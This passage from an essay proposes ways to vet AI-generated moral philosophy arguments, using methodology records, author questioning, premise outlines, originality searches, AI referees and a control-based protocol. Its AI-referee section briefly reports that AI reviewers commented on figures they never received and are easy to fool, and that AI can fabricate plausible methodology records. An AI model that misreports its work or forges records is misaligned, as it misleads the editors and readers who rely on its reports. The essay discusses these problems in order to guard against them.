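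In a small test, 20 participants each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one of them with the help of a checklist that a language model had already filled in. The checklist reduced the share of pairs they put in the opposite order to the conference's from 48%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, to 22%. But participants received the model's findings as well as the questions, so the test doesn't show how much the questions alone would help.

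Both tests measure error as distance from other referees' verdicts. If those referees overrate polish, a checklist learned from them could push a panel toward the same mistake while appearing to make it more accurate.

The method also leaves out originality. Liu and colleagues keep only points that can be checked against the paper itself, because language models check those most reliably. Their program therefore discards "This looks incremental", which is an evaluation, and the complaint that somebody has made the argument before, which can only be checked against the literature. A checklist learned from philosophy reports might cover whether a key word keeps its meaning and whether the essay answers a standard objection, and the plasma essay would pass. Editors would have to add a question by hand about what reason the essay gives that its closest predecessor did not.

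### Records of how an argument came about

Sakana's successful paper was its developers' favourite of 24 write-ups, which no referee could have known from reading it. A methodology report, like those the AI Philosophy Competition requires, can reveal this kind of selection. It should include which system wrote the essay, what its user asked for, who supplied the central reason, how many drafts there were and how one was chosen. If a program picked an essay from 500 drafts because referees would probably like it, their approval is weaker evidence that the essay is good.

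Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, proposes that journals assess the argument and the record separately. They would judge the essay in the usual way, then check whether the record shows where human judgement made a difference, how the argument developed, and whether the author understood and endorsed it. This would suit blinded refereeing, because referees could judge the text while somebody else read the record.

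Loi denies that such records are meant to let others reproduce the work, as a methods section does in science. The evidence for a philosophical claim is the argument, which is already on the page, and readers can test it by thinking it through. For Loi, the problem is that AI can produce an argument that nobody stands behind, and a reader could reproduce that argument perfectly without noticing that nobody does.

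This is persuasive about soundness, but repeating the process could answer other questions. If organisers gave the same system the same instructions 50 times and specialists found an insight in two of the essays, insights would have a rough base rate of 4% for that process. Repetition could also test claims about who contributed what. If the system produces the same central reason almost every time someone asks it to defend the thesis, its user probably did not need to supply that reason.

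Authors have reasons to leave their records incomplete. Loi argues that they face the most pressure to understate AI's role in their most important work, where admitting it could do them the most harm. AI can also fabricate a record with a plausible number of human corrections. Loi replies that readers with different ideas of good philosophy will look for different things, so no single forgery can satisfy them all. That seems optimistic, since a long enough forgery could include what each of them looks for. Records would be more trustworthy if entrants had to use the AI system through an account the organisers controlled, though entrants could still do preparatory work elsewhere.

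### Asking someone to answer for the argument

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wants authors to show that they understand what they submit. For the 2027 conference, authors must give their names, submit no more than five papers, and send a video explaining each one. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problems or know why anyone wanted to solve them.

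STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for a 20 to 30 minute video with at least one author visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Referees don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

The organisers call these policies experiments. One aim was to limit submissions, and the early figures are not encouraging. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, but in early November STOC listed 1,665, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years. The number may have fallen when the videos were due, since a paper without one counts as withdrawn. The old rules might also have led to far more submissions.

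A prepared talk is weak evidence of understanding, because AI can write the script. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. A referee could ask the person who submitted the essay on promises to state the argument without mentioning death, to say what would refute it, and to apply it to a friend in a permanent coma, who is alive but can't release anyone from a promise. Someone who had only memorised the essay would probably struggle with the last question. An editor could relay the questions in writing to keep the author anonymous, but the author could then give them to the AI.

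Answering a referee's questions well wouldn't show that the argument is new or sound, and a reason doesn't become worse because the person who submitted it can't explain it. Questioning is most useful where a charitable referee may have filled a gap in the argument without noticing. If the referee asks about the gap and gets no answer, the referee probably supplied the missing premise.

STOC also requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. A sponsor could take responsibility for an essay that no human wrote, and some philosophers have suggested letting each colleague sponsor one AI-written paper a year. The limit would again give people a reason to be selective about what they submit, because a sponsor who chose a pastiche would lose the chance to submit something better that year. A sponsor can answer for the references and the honesty of the methodology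 report, but is no better than a referee at recognising insight.

### Setting out the premises

Referees could also receive the argument in a form that makes its gaps easier to see. The essay on promises might come with this outline:

1. A promise binds partly because the person who received it can insist on it or release you from it.
2. A living stranger can do both.
3. A friend who has died can do neither.
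4. Nothing else about a promise to a dying friend makes up for that difference.
5. So a promise to a dying friend binds less tightly than a promise to a stranger.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, since friendship or the dying person's trust might well make up the difference. A fluent essay could easily leave that premise out, and a charitable referee might not notice.

Pensatura, the prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building, keeps records like this, along with rival readings of any disputed text an argument relies on. Once someone has translated an argument into formal language, Pensatura's Lean check would catch invalid steps without taking much of the referees' time.

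Lean would accept the argument about promises whether or not the fourth premise was true. The translation can also hide a mistake. "Binds less tightly" could mean that nobody can enforce the promise, or that breaking it is less wrong. If the essay confuses the two and the translator uses one symbol for both, the formal argument will be valid and won't show the mistake, so somebody still has to compare the formal version with the essay.

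An outline of the argument would let organisers separate referees' opinions of the premises from their reaction to the conclusion. One group could rate the premises before seeing the conclusion, and another could rate them after. If the second group rated them much lower, the likely reason would be disbelief in the conclusion. This wouldn't show which group was right, and specialists might guess the conclusion anyway, but editors would learn whether a rejection rested on a weak premise or on disbelief in the conclusion.

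A clearer record still leaves open what good philosophy is. Clay is asking other philosophers to help work out when such a system's philosophy should count as a success.

### Searching for earlier versions

Checking premises doesn't show whether an argument is new. The study that found plagiarism in AI research proposals suggests having a specialist assume that the argument is old and look for its source. The specialist should first write the central reason in one plain sentence, without the essay's examples or terminology, because an earlier version will probably have used different ones. AI search tools could then suggest sources in neighbouring fields and other languages. The specialist would compare each with the essay and, where possible, ask the closest source's author whether the essay makes the same argument.

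If the specialist finds nothing, readers need to know how good the search was. Organisers can measure that by including reworded old arguments among the essays. Suppose half of the essays at this stage restate old arguments, and specialists find the source of 80% of those. Out of 100 essays, they will reject 40 and pass 60, and ten of the 60 (17%) will still be restatements.

Specialists might also reject too many essays as unoriginal, because almost any moral argument resembles an earlier one if the summary is vague enough. Before rejecting an essay on this ground, they should have to say what it adds to its closest predecessor and why that is not enough.

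### AI referees

An AI referee could read every submission and help with many of these tasks at little cost. AI referees can also be more consistent than people. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models rank machine-learning papers by comparing them in pairs, and counted each model's top quarter as accepted. Models from the same company disagreed less often than the committees did in the two NeurIPS experiments. But two runs of one model are more like one referee reading a paper twice than like two referees. Some pairs of models from different companies also agreed less often than they would have by choosing at random.

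AI referees can agree with one another because they share preferences. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that AI referees' scores for ICLR papers correlated at 0.49 with one another but at only 0.15 with human referees' scores. The AI referees also asked the same questions about very different papers, and one stock phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. Ten such referees would therefore provide far fewer than ten independent opinions.

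In *All Accept, No Reject*, Verma and Landrum (2026) report that four of the six OpenAI models they tested as referees on 137 conference papers hardly ever rejected one. They found that the other two, o3 and GPT-5, were stricter but still very inaccurate about which papers to accept. Organisers could correct for leniency by raising the standard for acceptance, but that would not help if a referee can't tell good papers from bad ones.

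Newer results from machine learning conflict on whether LLM reviews track acceptance decisions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that three models gave accepted ICLR papers a median score two points higher than rejected ones. According to *PRISM* (2026), only human reviews predicted whether a conference would accept a paper.

Baumann and colleagues also compared human-written and AI-written reviews that ICLR had received. The human reviews scored a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI-written reviews. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, d′ is about 1.3 for people and 0.8 for AI. These figures measure agreement with the conference's own decisions, which the reviews helped to determine and which may have been wrong.

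A model can also agree with human decisions without recognising originality. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that finance papers were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three journal within two years if a model's score for them was one standard deviation higher. The score's predictive power came from the model's judgements of correctness and exposition, and a competent pastiche can have both qualities. Giving the model a guide to refereeing did not help.

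AI referees seem to be especially bad at judging novelty. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that AI had generated based on the scientists' own papers. When general-purpose AI judges rated the same hypotheses, their scores clustered a little above the middle of the scale, and their correlation with the scientists' scores never exceeded 0.35. The AI judges did about as well as chance when the task was in effect to pick the more novel of two hypotheses.

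Bao and colleagues then trained a model on the scientists' ratings, and it chose the hypothesis the scientist found more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. A model trained on moral philosophers' ratings might improve too. But it would learn what philosophers already tend to regard as original, so it would help least with arguments whose merit they are likely to miss.

AI referees are also easy to fool, according to reports including Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026) and *Style over Substance?* (2026).

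AI systems look more useful for finding errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that the best system they tested caught 71.6% of the errors they had planted in papers from eight subject areas. Six models together caught 83.3%, so some caught errors that others missed. Referees at the *BMJ* found only about 30% of planted major errors, but the papers and errors were too different for a fair comparison. Other AI systems do badly. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes some that missed errors and commented on figures they had not received. Organisers should therefore test the exact system they plan to use and have a person check every problem it reports.

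### A protocol for 100 arguments

Organisers could combine these changes to vet a batch of 100 AI-generated moral arguments. The numbers below are one reasonable choice.

1. **Set the rules.** Before anyone reads an essay, the organisers publish the conditions for accepting one and for declaring the whole procedure a failure. They recruit and pay 60 specialists as referees, and tell them that the batch will contain controls.
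2. **Collect the essays.** Each essay comes with a human sponsor, an outline of its premises and a methodology report. The organisers keep the sponsor's name and the report from the referees.
3. **Add 60 controls.** Twenty contain an insight and 40 are pastiche. Half of the pastiches are old arguments in new words, and the other half are good arguments without an essential step. A language model puts all 160 essays into the same style, and whoever supplied each one confirms that its argument has not changed.
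4. **Check references and logic.** Software looks for invented references and invalid steps, and AI referees suggest other errors. An essay drops out only if a person confirms a serious problem.
5. **Referee the essays.** Three specialists read each remaining essay independently, rating its premises before they see its conclusion. They then answer a short checklist, state the new reason in one sentence, say what would defeat it, and apply it to a case the essay doesn't mention. An essay goes forward if at least two of them identify the same new reason and think it is good. Even if all 160 essays reach this stage, no referee has to read more than eight.
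6. **Search for earlier versions.** Two other specialists assume that each surviving argument is old and try to find it.
7. **Ask questions.** An editor interviews each sponsor using the referees' questions, and gives the referees an anonymous transcript. For a control, someone who knows the essay plays the sponsor. The referees reject an essay if its argument turns out to need a premise that it doesn't contain.
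8. **Reveal the controls.** The organisers calculate the final hit and false-acceptance rates. They publish the accepted essays with their methodology reports and any objections that the referees could not resolve.

The procedure fails if it accepts fewer than 10 of the 20 insights or more than 8 of the 40 pastiches. A result exactly at both limits corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8. A procedure that accepted essays at random would pass less than 1% of the time, whatever share it accepted. One that accepted 60% of insights and 15% of pastiches would pass about 75% of the time. If the procedure fails, nobody should treat any of the accepted essays as vetted.

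A procedure that passes may still accept few or none of the AI-generated essays, which would be a finding about the AI system, not a failure of the referees. The controls also help to interpret acceptances. Suppose the final acceptance rates are 60% for insights and 15% for pastiche, and the procedure accepts 18 of the 100 AI-generated essays. If all 100 were pastiche, it would have accepted about 15. The estimated number of insights is therefore (18 − 15) ÷ (0.60 − 0.15), or about seven, of which the procedure would have accepted about four. With so few essays and controls, the true number could be anywhere from none to about a third of the batch.

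The test depends on the 20 insights being real. If the specialists who chose them were wrong, a pass shows only that the referees share their taste. The organisers should therefore also publish a random sample of the rejected essays alongside the accepted ones, without revealing which are which until other philosophers have had a few years to respond. If philosophers working on those topics used the rejected arguments, or had to answer them, as often as the accepted ones, the referees' verdicts would have been worth little, even if the referees had passed the test with the controls.
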